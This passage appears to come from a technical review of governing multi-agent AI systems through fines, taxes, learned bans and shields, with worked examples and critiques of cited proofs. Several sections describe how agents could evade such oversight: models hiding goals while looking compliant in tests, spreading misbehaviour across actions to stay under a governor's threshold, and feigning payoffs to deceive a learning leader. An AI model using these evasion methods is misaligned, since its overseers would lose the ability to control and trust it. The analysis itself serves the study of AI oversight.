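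Rewards can work even when the governor cannot see the action, if it can see a result. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a gold mine whose owner cannot tell whether the miner works hard. The mine yields either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger yield from one third to two thirds. A miner on a fixed wage has no reason to work hard, so the owner pays the lowest possible wage, zero in this example, and expects a profit of $1,000. With a $100 bonus for the larger yield, the miner can expect to earn about $33 more by working hard. If that is enough to make the effort worthwhile, the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

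Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design. Rauba and colleagues describe it as combining a rule about which outcomes are possible with a rule about who pays whom, so it includes both restrictions and incentives.

### Deterring collusion over several rounds

A governor that acts for customers wants to make collusion between sellers unprofitable. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, state the condition that a sanction must meet, which they use to motivate the penalties in a market experiment with language-model firms. Let Δ*π* be the extra profit a firm makes per round by colluding, *p* the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a sanction, and *S* the loss that the sanction causes, including fines and any profit lost during a suspension. A colluding firm gains Δ*π* and expects to lose *pS*, so collusion does not pay if

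*pS* ≥ Δ*π*

This is the rule for fines in the prisoner's dilemma, with Δ*π* in place of the gain of 2.

The units do not match, however. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues define Δ*π* as the gain in one round, but *p* as the probability of a sanction within a monitoring window, which can last several rounds. A firm that colludes throughout a window of *k* rounds collects the gain *k* times and faces the probability *p* once. The condition should therefore be

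*pS* ≥ *k*Δ*π*

In the Cournot game with two firms, each firm earned 1,296 per round when they competed and 1,458 when both held output down to 27 units, so Δ*π* is 162. Suppose the window lasts five rounds and the governor detects collusion in half of all windows. Under the original condition, a sanction of 324 is enough. But a firm that colludes for five rounds gains 810 and expects to lose only 162, so it will keep colluding. The sanction has to be at least 1,620. A single fine of one round's entire profit, the highest rate in the market experiment, would be 1,458 here and would deter the firms only if the chance of detection were at least 56%.

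False accusations weaken deterrence too. If competing firms also face a sanction with probability *p*₀, colluding raises the risk of a sanction by only *p* − *p*₀. With a 10% chance of a false accusation per window, the sanction in the example would have to rise from 1,620 to 2,025. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their detector to make few false accusations, so it misses some collusion in the early rounds.

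They also argue that a sanctioned firm needs a way back to good standing. If it expected the same treatment whatever it did, it would have no reason to stop colluding and might try to hide the collusion instead.

Even a well-chosen sanction may become inadequate. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that incentives weaken as participants adapt, and that institutions stop working unless they are updated. If the firms learned to collude in ways that halved the chance of detection, the necessary sanction would double to 3,240.

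### Taxing agents that put a goal first

So far, every agent has weighed the fine against the gain on a single scale, but some agents may have a goal that they will not trade for any amount of money. In *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023) work out what taxes can achieve with such agents. In a concurrent game, all agents act at the same time in each round, their joint actions determine the next state, and play goes on forever.

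Each agent's goal is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic in order to describe sequences of events. "Always not crashed" describes a robot that never crashes, and "always eventually at the charger" describes one that keeps returning to its charger. Actions also have costs. An agent's first priority is to achieve its goal, and its second is to keep its average cost per round low.

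Hyland and colleagues express this ranking in numbers. If an agent's average cost is *c* and the highest cost it could incur in a round is *c*\*, its utility is 1 + *c*\* − *c* when it achieves its goal and −*c* when it does not. The most costly success therefore has a utility of 1, while a failure that costs nothing has a utility of 0. A tax that raises the highest possible cost also raises the bonus for success, so any success is still worth more than any failure. The claim that no tax can move an agent away from its goal is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a finding about real agents.

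Taxes can still influence how an agent achieves its goal. In one of Hyland and colleagues' examples, two robots share a grid with some apples and a basket. Their only goal is never to crash, which they could achieve by standing still forever. A governor that wants apples in the basket can encourage deliveries by taxing idleness, because the robots can deliver apples without crashing. If a robot's goal were never to touch an apple, no tax could make it deliver them, and the governor would need a different robot for the task.

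#### Static and dynamic taxes

A static tax charges the same amount whenever agents take the same joint action in the same state, while a dynamic tax can also depend on what happened earlier. Formally, a dynamic tax is a small machine that updates its internal state after each round and sets the next round's taxes.

Hyland and colleagues prove that dynamic taxes can achieve things that static ones cannot. Suppose the governor wants agents never to enter a certain room, and a static tax charges 100 per visit. An agent that enters once and never returns pays an average of 100/*n* over *n* rounds, which shrinks towards zero as play continues, so in an infinite game the visit is effectively free. A dynamic tax can charge more in every round after the first visit, which raises the average permanently.

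This advantage depends partly on how the agents weigh immediate and future penalties. A single charge of 100 would matter to an agent that cares more about the next few rounds than the distant future. Permanent punishment is also harsh if agents sometimes enter the room by mistake.

#### Finding a tax that works

A modest aim is to find a tax that leaves at least one equilibrium in which the governor gets what it wants. Hyland and colleagues show that the governor can first raise costs until every action costs the same, so that agents choose based only on their goals. If no equilibrium of the resulting game satisfies the governor, no other tax will produce one. An agent that would abandon an outcome in that game does so to achieve its goal, and a tax can't outweigh that. A ban might work, because it can block the action that achieves the goal.

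This problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, even for static taxes. In the worst case, the time to solve it grows as an exponential of an exponential. If a problem of size *n* took 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, size 5 would need about 4 billion steps and size 6 about 18 billion billion. Mathematicians have proved that no fast general method exists for 2EXPTIME-complete problems, whereas this is only a conjecture for NP-complete problems, such as finding useful social laws.

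Ensuring that one good equilibrium exists may not be enough, because the agents may settle on a bad one. A stronger aim is a tax under which equilibria exist and all of them satisfy the governor. To achieve this, the governor must be able to give some agent a reason to leave each bad equilibrium, without asking it to give up a goal it would otherwise achieve. The governor also can't remove three outcomes by making the same agent prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, because one agent can't hold all three preferences at once. This problem is at least as hard as ensuring one good equilibrium, and Hyland and colleagues left open how much harder it is.

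### When to charge the fine

Cao, Hua and Liu (2026), in *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback*, argue that the governor of a shared resource, such as a fishery, should impose fines when the resource is plentiful rather than save them for when it is scarce, even though overuse seems most dangerous then. In their model, members of a very large population play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, and whichever strategy earns more becomes more common. The resource grows when enough agents cooperate and shrinks otherwise, and its level affects the payoffs.

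In one of their examples, defecting against a cooperator gains 1.5 whether the resource is abundant or scarce. Defecting against another defector gains 1 under abundance and 0.5 under scarcity. The resource grows only while more than 83% of agents cooperate. Cao and colleagues compare a fine that applies under abundance with one that applies under scarcity. Each fades gradually as conditions change, so an abundance fine of 3 amounts to 0.9 when the resource is at 30% of its maximum. Their formulas give these long-run outcomes:

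| Fine | Charged under abundance | Charged under scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Everyone defects, resource gone | Everyone defects, resource gone |
| 1 | Everyone defects, resource gone | 50% cooperate, resource gone |
| 1.6 | Full cooperation and full resource, or collapse | 83% cooperate, resource at 16% |
| 3 | Full cooperation and full resource, or collapse | 83% cooperate, resource at 54% |

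The difference comes from the feedback between the fine and the resource. Under the abundance scheme, a high resource level keeps the fine high, which encourages cooperation and keeps the resource high. When the resource falls, the fine falls too, so more agents defect and the resource falls further. The population ends at one extreme or the other, depending on where it starts. In Cao and colleagues' simulations, full cooperation required a very favourable start. A population with 90% cooperators and the resource at 70% reached it, while one with 35% cooperators and the resource at 30% collapsed.

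Under the scarcity scheme, a shortage raises the fine, which increases cooperation and lets the resource recover. The recovery then lowers the fine, and defection returns. The population can settle at a mix of cooperation and defection, as in the table, but it can also overshoot. With another set of payoffs, a scarcity fine of 2 produced ever wider swings between plenty and depletion, a fine of 2.5 produced regular cycles, and the population settled only with a larger fine.

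Cao and colleagues conclude that governors should impose penalties early, while conditions are still good, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. If the resource is already nearly gone, the abundance fine is close to zero and does nothing, whereas a scarcity fine of 3 restores about half of the resource as long as some cooperators and some resource remain at the start. Each fine also disappears under one of the two conditions. By the same equations, a fine above 1.5 that never fades would make cooperation the better choice at all times and lead to full cooperation even from a poor start, so a governor that can enforce a fine constantly should do so.

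The model also assumes fines have a fixed size and take effect immediately. A fishery authority that needs a year to notice a decline might see swings where the model predicts a stable balance.

### What rules cannot cover

A governor can fine or reward only what it can recognise. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that this limit causes a loss that no realistic set of rules can eliminate, and that agents therefore also need to care about one another's welfare.

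One example is a software project that two firms' AI agents carry out together. A contract can stop an agent from contributing nothing, but it cannot specify how much care the agent takes, because neither firm could prove to a court how careful an agent was. Both agents obey the contract but make little effort, although both would be better off if both made more.

In their formal argument, Huang and colleagues group together possible situations that the rules cannot distinguish, so the same rules apply throughout a group even if the best actions differ from one situation to another. They assume that, whatever the rules, there is some chance of a situation in which no outcome with the highest total payoff is an equilibrium. Self-interested agents will therefore fall short of the highest total on average.

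That step is short because the assumption contains most of the conclusion, so much depends on when the assumption holds. For social dilemmas where an agent always does better by defecting, Huang and colleagues give two conditions, either of which is enough for it to hold. The first is that the available evidence looks the same whether an agent cooperated or defected. Any fine then falls equally on both choices, so the agent still gains by defecting. The second is that the gain from defecting exceeds the largest penalty the governor can impose. For example, a penalty of at most 6 will not deter an agent that gains 10 by defecting.

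A reward can work even when effort is hidden, provided that something observable depends on that effort. The mine owner could not observe the miner's effort, but the yield gave some indication of it, and a bonus tied to the yield solved the problem. Whether a similar bonus could work for the software project depends on whether the firms can verify something that reflects the care each agent took, such as the number of faults that customers report.

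Huang and colleagues also discuss an older objection. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that people can write adequate contracts without describing every future event. If the parties can predict the possible payoffs and commit never to renegotiate, the contract can refer to the payoffs instead of the events. Other economists doubt that such a commitment is realistic.

### Agents that care about the total

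Huang and colleagues call an agent prosocial if it maximises *u* + *λW*, where *u* is its own payoff, *W* is the total payoff of all agents and *λ* is a positive weight. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other agent cooperates, this sum is 3 + 6*λ* for cooperating and 5 + 5*λ* for defecting. The agent therefore cooperates if *λ* exceeds 2, which means it gives the other agent's payoff more than two thirds of the weight it gives its own. If the other agent defects, a *λ* above 1/3 is enough.

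With a large enough *λ*, agents can sustain the best outcome even where the rules can't, because they can act on information that a court can't verify. Huang and colleagues' proof requires the agents to know enough to identify that outcome. If the best action depends on next month's weather, agents with a large *λ* still need a forecast to identify it.

To test the idea, Huang and colleagues gave five language models thirty versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which each agent also chose a hidden level of effort. The agents could negotiate contracts that software enforced. Under these contracts, agents told to maximise their own payoff reached the best total in 39% of games, while agents told to maximise the group's payoff almost always did. Without the hidden choice of effort, the gap shrank from about 60 percentage points to 16, a difference that chance could explain. The theory predicts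 this pattern. But agents told to maximise the total will naturally do well on a test that measures it, so the experiment shows what prosocial motives would achieve, not whether developers can reliably create them. Agents with neither instruction reached the best total in 87% of games with enforced contracts and 9% without any contract, which suggests that enforced rules can greatly improve cooperation even when agents aren't told to be prosocial.

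Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can bring down a cooperative group, and suggest that agents could inspect each other's code before working together.

It also matters whose payoffs *W* includes. In the Cournot game, two firms that cared only about their joint profit would restrict output as a cartel does, at the buyers' expense. Such agents would serve the public only if *W* also included the payoffs of the people outside the game.

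### Motives that nobody can inspect

In a companion to the collusion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on an agent's motives. They say that training can give a model goals that its developers neither intended nor noticed, and that a capable model may appear compliant in tests while pursuing other goals.

Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game, on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent skilfully ran past it to the right-hand end. During training, an agent that had learned to reach the coin would have behaved identically to one that had learned to go right. Similarly, a test of prosocial motives can't distinguish a prosocial agent from a selfish one if the selfish agent would also cooperate in the test.

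Pierucci and colleagues would keep training models to behave well, but they want safety to depend on monitoring, rewarding and sanctioning agents while they operate. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues similarly argue that a governor can rely on agents to respond to payoffs and access rights, but should not assume they have accepted its norms.

This does not answer Huang and colleagues' objection, since monitoring cannot lead to punishment for actions that leave no trace. Whether a fine deters an agent also depends on the agent's motives. If an agent can have a hidden goal, it might rank that goal above every cost, as in Hyland and colleagues' model, and would then pay the fine and carry on. The last penalty on Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' scale does not have this weakness because it is a restriction that suspends a firm from the market and sets its output to zero.

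## Simulations in which a governor learns restrictions by watching agents

A governor that cannot inspect agents' motives can still see what they do. It might try to work out each agent's goal from its actions and choose rules accordingly, but Oesterle gives a small example of how this can fail. Two agents, X and Y, each pick 0 or 1 at every step, and an observer sees the following:

| Step | X picks | Y picks | Result |
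|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | System stays in state A |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | System stays in state A |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | System moves to state B |

Suppose the system moves to B whenever the two picks match. X may have wanted to stay in A. If so, it switched to 0 in step 2 because it expected Y to pick 1, and in step 3 it made the same guess and was wrong. But X may equally have wanted to reach B. In that case, it failed to match Y in step 1, copied Y's 0 in step 2 just as Y changed, and matched Y in step 3 by staying with 0. Both explanations fit all three steps, and a longer record would show which is correct only if the observer knew how X predicts Y.

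Oesterle published an early version of his method in *Toward a Self-Learning Governance Loop for Competitive Multi-Attribute MAS* (2021), under the name Pernpeintner. He notes that an agent's actions may not reveal its goals, because it may be giving way to a stronger competitor or trying to mislead whoever is watching. His governor therefore doesn't infer goals. It uses the agents' past actions to forecast their next ones, and bans actions that would be dangerous given that forecast.

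### Counting actions and banning the costliest

The running example is a smart home with 128 possible states, described by seven on-off variables: time of day, occupancy, window, blinds, heating, lights and alarm. At each step an agent can switch one of the last five variables or do nothing, so it has six actions. If several agents pick the same variable, it switches only once. The governor's task is to avoid certain states, such as an open window while the heating is on.

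The governor counts how often each agent has taken each action in each state. With three agents, the table has 3 × 128 × 6 = 2,304 entries. Before every step, the governor runs this procedure:

1. Turn the counts for the current state into probabilities. An agent that has been in this state twice, and switched the lights once and the window once, gets 50% for each. An agent with no record in this state gets the same probability for all six actions.
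2. Multiply the agents' probabilities to get the probability of each joint action, meaning a combination of one action per agent.
3. Multiply each of these by the cost of the state that the joint action leads to. If bad states cost 1 and all others cost 0, the total is the forecast risk of a bad state.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold *α*, give each action of each agent a score, which is the summed cost of all joint actions that include it. Ban the action with the highest score and delete its joint actions from the calculation. The governor may never ban doing nothing.
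5. Repeat step 4 until the total is no higher than *α*.

If two agents are in a house with the window open and the heating on, and the governor has no record of this state, it gives each of the 36 joint actions a probability of 1/36. The house stays in this bad state under the 16 joint actions in which neither agent touches the window or the heating, so the forecast risk is 44%. For two agents, Oesterle sets *α* at 1.5/36, or about 4.2%. The governor bans blinds, lights and alarm for one agent, since each of these appears in four bad joint actions, and then bans the same three for the other. The only bad joint action left is the one where both agents do nothing, so the risk falls to 1/36, or 2.8%, and the governor stops because this is below *α*. The bans are sensible because they steer both agents towards the window and the heating.

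### The smart-home test

Oesterle tested the method with two, three and five agents, averaging ten runs of about 100 steps for each number of agents. He generated the agents' behaviour at random and then kept it fixed. In one version, each agent always took the same action in a given state, and in the other, it chose according to fixed probabilities. A quarter of all states were bad, meaning that a window was open while the heating was on. Without a governor, the house was in a bad state about 25% of the time.

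The governor substantially reduced violations in every version of the test. Both violations and the share of actions it banned kept falling during a run, so it was evidently learning which bans were necessary.

The improvement was smaller with more agents, which *Governing Black-Box Agents in Competitive Multi-Agent Systems* (Pernpeintner, Bartelt and Stuckenschmidt, 2021) also reports. Oesterle suspects that the forecast becomes too spread out, so that a few joint actions stand out as dangerous less often, because two agents have 36 joint actions, three have 216 and five have 7,776. He says this needs testing. A more lenient threshold does not explain the smaller improvement, since *α* was 1.5 divided by the number of joint actions and fell from 4.2% with two agents to 0.02% with five.

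Scarce data may also have contributed. The five variables that the agents control have 32 combinations, so in 100 steps the governor saw each combination about three times on average, or less often if the time of day and occupancy also changed. Three observations are enough to predict an agent that always does the same thing, but they give only a rough estimate of how an agent that chooses at random will behave. With five agents, the governor multiplies five of these estimates together.

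The method would be hard to use on a larger group, because the governor goes through every joint action before each step, and ten agents with six actions each have about 60 million joint actions. A poster by Pernpeintner lists other drawbacks. The table covers a fixed set of agents, so the governor has no information about a newcomer, and an agent's permitted actions can keep changing because the governor recomputes everything at each step. The bans also apply to individual agents, so this governor does not provide the uniform treatment that Oesterle defends elsewhere as fair.

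The larger limitation is that the simulated agents had habits but no goals. Oesterle counts this in the method's favour, because the governor succeeded even though random behaviour probably matches no consistent ranking of the states. But the test therefore left out strategic behaviour, which was the reason the method avoids inferring goals.

### Testing the guarantee by hand

Oesterle gives a proof that this procedure ends with an expected cost of at most *α*, as long as the forecast cost of everyone doing nothing is no higher than *α*. The theorem also states that the resulting set of bans is minimal, meaning that no less restrictive set would keep the expected cost within *α*. If bad states cost 1 and others cost 0, Oesterle interprets *α* as an upper limit on the probability of a bad state in the next step. A small example contradicts both the limit and the claim of minimality.

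An empty house has its alarm on and its lights off, and the governor wants to keep it that way. Agent 1 does nothing with probability 0.4 and moves the blinds with probability 0.6, which is harmless. Agent 2 does nothing with probability 0.2, switches the alarm off with 0.4 and turns the lights on with 0.4. The risk of a violation is 0.8, and agent 2 is responsible for all of it. The expected costs are:

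| | Agent 2 does nothing | Agent 2 switches alarm off | Agent 2 turns lights on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 does nothing** | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | – |
| **Agent 1 moves blinds** | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| **Score** | – | 0.40 | 0.40 | |

Moving the blinds has the highest score, so the governor bans it first. This deletes the second row and leaves a total of 0.32. With a threshold of 0.35, the governor stops there. But agent 1 now always does nothing and agent 2 behaves as before, so the true risk is still 0.8.

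The procedure goes wrong because it drops the probability of a banned action from the calculation. Agent 1 has to choose an action, and once the blinds are off limits, the only one left is doing nothing, so the probability of that should rise from 0.4 to 1. Oesterle assumes that a ban leaves the relative probabilities of the other actions unchanged, and he mentions that they then need normalising (rescaling to add up to 1). The procedure in his thesis never does this, and neither does the one that Pernpeintner published in 2021, where the theorem appears without its proof.

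With rescaling, the numbers correctly show what causes the risk. Banning the blinds leaves the risk at 0.8. Banning the alarm switch lowers it only to 0.67, because agent 2 then turns on the lights twice as often as it does nothing. Banning both the alarm switch and the lights lowers the risk to zero.

The same error affects the house with the open window. After the six bans, each agent can still do nothing, switch the window or switch the heating. If these three actions are equally likely, the probability that both agents do nothing is 1/9, or 11%. That is four times the governor's figure of 2.8% and well above the threshold of 4.2%.

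The bans may not be minimal, as lowering the threshold in the alarm example to 0.1 shows. The governor again bans the blinds first and reaches 0.32. It then bans the alarm switch, which leaves 0.16, and finally the lights, which leaves 0. Banning only the alarm switch and the lights would also have given 0, so banning all three actions isn't minimal even by the procedure's own unscaled costs.

Oesterle's proof assumes that lifting an early ban would add at least as much cost as lifting the last one. But an action's score depends on what else agents can still do when the governor computes it. The blinds scored 0.48 only because agent 2 could still reach the alarm and the lights. Once it can't, allowing the blinds again adds no cost. The governor would discover this if it finished by trying to lift each ban in turn.

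None of this invalidates the smart-home results, which count actual violations rather than predicted ones. But an operator who sets *α* to 5% cannot assume the risk is below 5%, and some agents may lose harmless options because of what other agents do.

Another weakness of the counting is that the governor also records choices agents make while a ban is in force, so an effective ban gradually weakens the evidence for keeping it. Suppose one of two agents once opened a window in a state where doing so is always harmful, and the governor banned it. On every later visit to that state, the agent does something else. After 24 recorded choices, opening the window accounts for only 1/24 of them, which is exactly the threshold for two agents, so the governor lifts the ban.

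### A governor that learns by trial and error

In *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues replaced the table of counts with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. The governor's action is to choose which actions to permit, and its reward is its objective. It treats the agents as part of the environment. As in the traffic-light example, what it permits an agent to do depends on both the overall state and what that agent can see.

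They tested this governor on a game called the Dining Diplomats. Agents sit in a circle, and at each step every agent plays one of several cards. An agent sees only its own card and those of its two neighbours. The governor sees all the cards and gets a reward of 1 if they are all the same, and 0 otherwise. The experiment compared three regimes:

- **Ungoverned:** there is no governor, and each agent gets a reward when its own card matches both neighbours' cards.
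- **Fully controlled:** there is a governor, and agents get a reward only when all the cards in the circle match.
- **Governed:** there is a governor, and agents get the same local reward as in the ungoverned regime.

Oesterle and colleagues ran the game ten times for 5 million steps under each regime and at each of four sizes. The agents and the governor used the same standard learning algorithm. The third column below gives the chance that all the cards match if every agent picks at random.

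| Size | Agents and cards | Random match | Ungoverned | Fully controlled | Governed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5 agents, 3 cards | 1 in 81 | Succeeds, but not perfectly | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| Small | 10 agents, 5 cards | 1 in 2 million | Struggles | Good | Good |
| Medium | 15 agents, 7 cards | 1 in 680 billion | Never succeeds | About half as good as governed | Best of the three |
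| Large | 20 agents, 10 cards | 1 in 10 billion billion | Never succeeds | Never succeeds | Above 15–20% of steps in four runs of ten |

Results varied widely between runs of the same size. Oesterle and colleagues conclude that a governor and free agents together do better than either central control or no control. In their explanation, the governor has a goal for the group but no method for reaching it, while the agents can find small adjustments that help locally. They also stress that the governor left the agents some freedom in the harder games without being instructed to.

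However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of freedom. The governor has the same powers in the "fully controlled" and "governed" regimes, which differ only in what the agents are rewarded for. In the medium game, even the "fully controlled" governor left agents a choice of several cards. The governor banned about the same share of cards in both regimes, so the advantage of the governed regime probably comes from the agents' local rewards, which arrive far more often than rewards for a full match. A test of freedom would keep the agents' rewards the same and compare a governor that must permit exactly one card with one that may permit several.

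Full control also has a perfect solution at every size, because permitting only card 1 makes every step a success. A person could easily write that rule, but the "fully controlled" governor never found one like it in the large game and so scored nothing. Its failure reflects the difficulty of learning from rare rewards more than a weakness of central control. If 15 agents choose at random among seven cards, a full match is so unlikely that 5 million steps will almost certainly not produce one. The chance rises to 1 in 16,384 if the governor happens to leave all of them the same two cards, and it can then start to learn.

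The large game also gives only weak evidence that the governor learned to value the agents' freedom. The governor banned about 50% of the cards, but every governor began at about 50% because its initial rule was random. The small game gives stronger evidence, because the governor got good results while mostly leaving agents two or three of the five cards, though it sometimes left them only one.

The agents' goals also did not conflict with the governor's. If every agent's card matches both of its neighbours' cards, then all the cards in the circle match, so all the agents are satisfied exactly when the governor is. Hammond and colleagues call this kind of problem miscoordination, and it is easier to govern than one in which goals conflict. Oesterle and colleagues acknowledge that the goals were strongly correlated and leave open how conflicting goals would affect the governor's learning.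 The experiment therefore provides no evidence about social dilemmas.

Oesterle and colleagues also tried to make the governor more lenient by penalizing it in proportion to the share of cards it banned. It dropped nearly all its bans early in training and introduced better ones later. Overall it did much worse, even without counting the penalty, and in many runs the cards never all matched, even in small games. Early in training, the penalty was certain and the reward very rare, so lifting bans was the only dependable way for the governor to improve its score.

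Training on this scale would be difficult outside a simulation. The governor makes a decision for every agent at every step, or 100 million decisions in one run with 20 agents. Oesterle points out that a governor for real agents needs a sensible policy from its first day. He adds that the rules a governor learns are hard to interpret and can change unpredictably, which makes it harder to persuade anyone to accept them.

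### Agents that adapt to the governor

The smart-home agents never changed their habits, but real agents would respond to a ban, and each response would change the problem the governor is trying to solve. Agents may behave erratically for a while after a new rule, and the governor can't see what the rule achieves until they settle down. If settling took 10,000 steps, the governor could judge only 500 rules in a run of 5 million steps.

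A table of counts reacts slowly for a different reason: it gives old observations as much weight as new ones. If an agent has opened the window 100 times in some state and then switches permanently to the blinds, the governor needs another 100 visits to that state before it considers the two equally likely. Oesterle expects governors to do better with agents that change little, such as self-driving cars whose certification limits how far their behaviour may drift.

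An agent that knew the procedure could also influence the rules on purpose, by spreading its misbehaviour across several actions. In the alarm example, agent 2 caused all the trouble, but agent 1 lost the use of its blinds. If agent 2 had only ever switched off the alarm, with probability 0.8, that action would have scored 0.8 and the governor would have banned it immediately. Agent 2 instead split the same misbehaviour equally between the alarm and the lights, which kept each score at 0.40, below the 0.48 for the blinds. With a threshold of 0.35, the governor banned none of its actions.

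Rescaling the probabilities would stop that trick, but others would remain. Game theorists study them in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. A governor is a leader in this sense. Suppose it is deciding whether to close a bay to a fishing crew or ban the crew's nets, and the payoffs per round are as follows:

| Rule | Crew's fishing | Governor's payoff | Crew's payoff |
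|---|---|---|---|
| Close the bay | Light | 4 | 2 |
| Close the bay | Heavy | 0 | 1 |
| Ban nets | Light | 3 | 5 |
| Ban nets | Heavy | 1 | 4 |

Under either rule, the crew does better in any one round by fishing lightly. If it always fishes lightly, the governor tries both rules, gets 4 from closing the bay and 3 from banning nets, and closes the bay, which leaves the crew with 2. But if the crew fishes heavily whenever the bay is closed, the governor gets 0 and 3 and settles on banning nets, which gives the crew 5. By pretending, the crew gets 1 less in each round that the governor tries closing the bay, and 3 more in every round after that. The governor cannot tell from the crew's actions that the crew is pretending, just as the observer could not tell what X wanted.

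*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) analyses followers that deceive a leader by consistently acting as if they had different payoffs. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, proved that in several models of how the leader learns, a follower can always compute which false payoffs will get it the best result, or close to it. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, showed that even a follower that does not know the leader's payoffs at the start can discover the best deception by watching how the leader responds to different behaviour, in a number of trials that grows only polynomially.

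These results also apply to some leaders that learn by trial and error. Many learning algorithms have a "no-regret" guarantee, meaning that in the long run they earn on average about as much as the best single choice would have. According to *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024), a follower that knows the leader's payoffs can mislead such an algorithm. The guarantee still holds, but only relative to the behaviour the follower chooses to show. In the fishing example, banning nets is the governor's best response to a crew that fishes heavily whenever the bay is closed.

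All of this concerns a single follower. If ten crews shared the bay, each would prefer that the others do the heavy fishing needed to mislead the governor, so the deception would itself be a social dilemma. A governor may therefore be safer with many small agents than with a few large ones, if the agents cannot coordinate or do not all have the same owner.

A governor can get reasonable results against agents that simply learn from experience. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria* (2025) studies a leader facing a follower that favours the actions that would have given it the highest average reward so far. The leader can find a strategy that small changes would barely improve, but the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the precision required. The paper proves that no method can avoid this growth. For instance, if a precision of 0.1 took about 1,000 rounds, a precision of 0.05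 could take about a million.

Complete protection from manipulation is probably out of reach for larger groups. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) shows that an efficient learning method that nobody could manipulate in any game with more than two players would also give an efficient way to approximate Nash equilibria in two-player games to high precision, and most researchers doubt that one exists. The result applies to methods that must work in every game, so a governor could still be hard to manipulate in a particular market or network.

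### Shields and learned rulebooks

Recent work on learned restrictions mostly avoids the problem of adaptation by studying a single agent or a cooperative team. Much of it concerns shields, which are programs that block unsafe actions while an agent is still learning. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that learns together with the agent. The shield is given the states that can follow each action but not their probabilities, which it estimates by counting how often each state occurs after the action.

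This shield counts the environment's responses rather than the agent's choices, which Oesterle's governor counts. The shield permits an action if an agent that chooses well afterwards would have a high enough probability of staying safe for a set number of steps. If no action meets that standard, it permits the safest action and any that are nearly as safe. Because the shield doesn't predict which action the agent will pick, it has no action probabilities to rescale after a ban.

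It also allows for scarce data. One version calculates a range for each probability with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. At 95% confidence, a share observed in 100 trials is accurate to within 14 percentage points, but a share observed in three trials is accurate only to within 78. The smart-home test had roughly three visits per state, and Oesterle's governor treated the observed shares as exact.

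The shield then needs a rule for acting on a range of probabilities. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the operator tolerates 20%. A cautious shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and permits it. Brorholt and colleagues point out that excessive caution can become permanent, because the agent must try an action before the shield can learn that it is safe. An optimistic shield avoids this problem, but some of the actions it permits may lead to unsafe states.

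Their method assumes that the environment's probabilities stay the same. In a group, the result of one agent's action depends on what the others do, so the estimates become outdated whenever the others adapt. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, presents shields for groups of agents. These shields need neither a model of the environment nor a prior definition of what is unsafe, and they greatly reduced safety violations with little loss of performance. However, the agents cooperate and can see the whole state, so they have no reason to mislead the shield.

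*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes an evolutionary search, run in simulations, for plain-English rules for language-model agents. It compares the resulting rules with rulebooks written by people and by a language model in one attempt. People can read these rules, unlike those inside a neural network, but an agent could ignore them because they are instructions, not restrictions.

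*Internal vs. External* (2026) includes an evolved rulebook for a game in which teams gather resources and an overseer removes the agent with the lowest deposits every ten turns. The top rule is to deposit any resource the team needs before doing anything else. The second is for each agent to keep its deposits well above those of the teammate with the least. Someone still comes last even if everyone follows the second rule, so it may speed up the work but cannot protect every agent from removal.

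Agent-Sentry, a 2026 system described in the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), comes closer to a learned restriction on language-model agents. It limits which software tools an agent may call, and with what inputs, according to learned behaviour and what the user intended. Past behaviour has the opposite effect in Oesterle's procedure, where the governor is more likely to ban a harmful action the more often an agent has taken it. A system that treats familiar behaviour as normal becomes more likely to permit that action. To keep a harmful option open, an agent would have to use it rarely under Oesterle's governor, but often from the start under the other kind of system.

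## Simulations of learned incentives and of tolls compared with restrictions

A ban changes what agents can do in the next step, but a payment has no effect until agents have learned that one action now earns more than another, which may take many rounds. A governor that learns what to pay by ordinary trial and error therefore has trouble connecting a payment with the cooperation it eventually produces.

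### Anticipating the agents' next step

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, addressed this delay by making the governor predict how its incentives will change what the agents learn next. Their governor watches two agents play a social dilemma, rewards or penalizes each after every round, and tries to raise their total payoff from the game itself.

Each agent *i* has a number *θᵢ* that sets its probability of cooperating. After every round it adjusts this number in the direction that raises its expected income:

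Δ*θᵢ* = *ηᵢ* × ∂(*Vᵢ* + *Pᵢ*)/∂*θᵢ*

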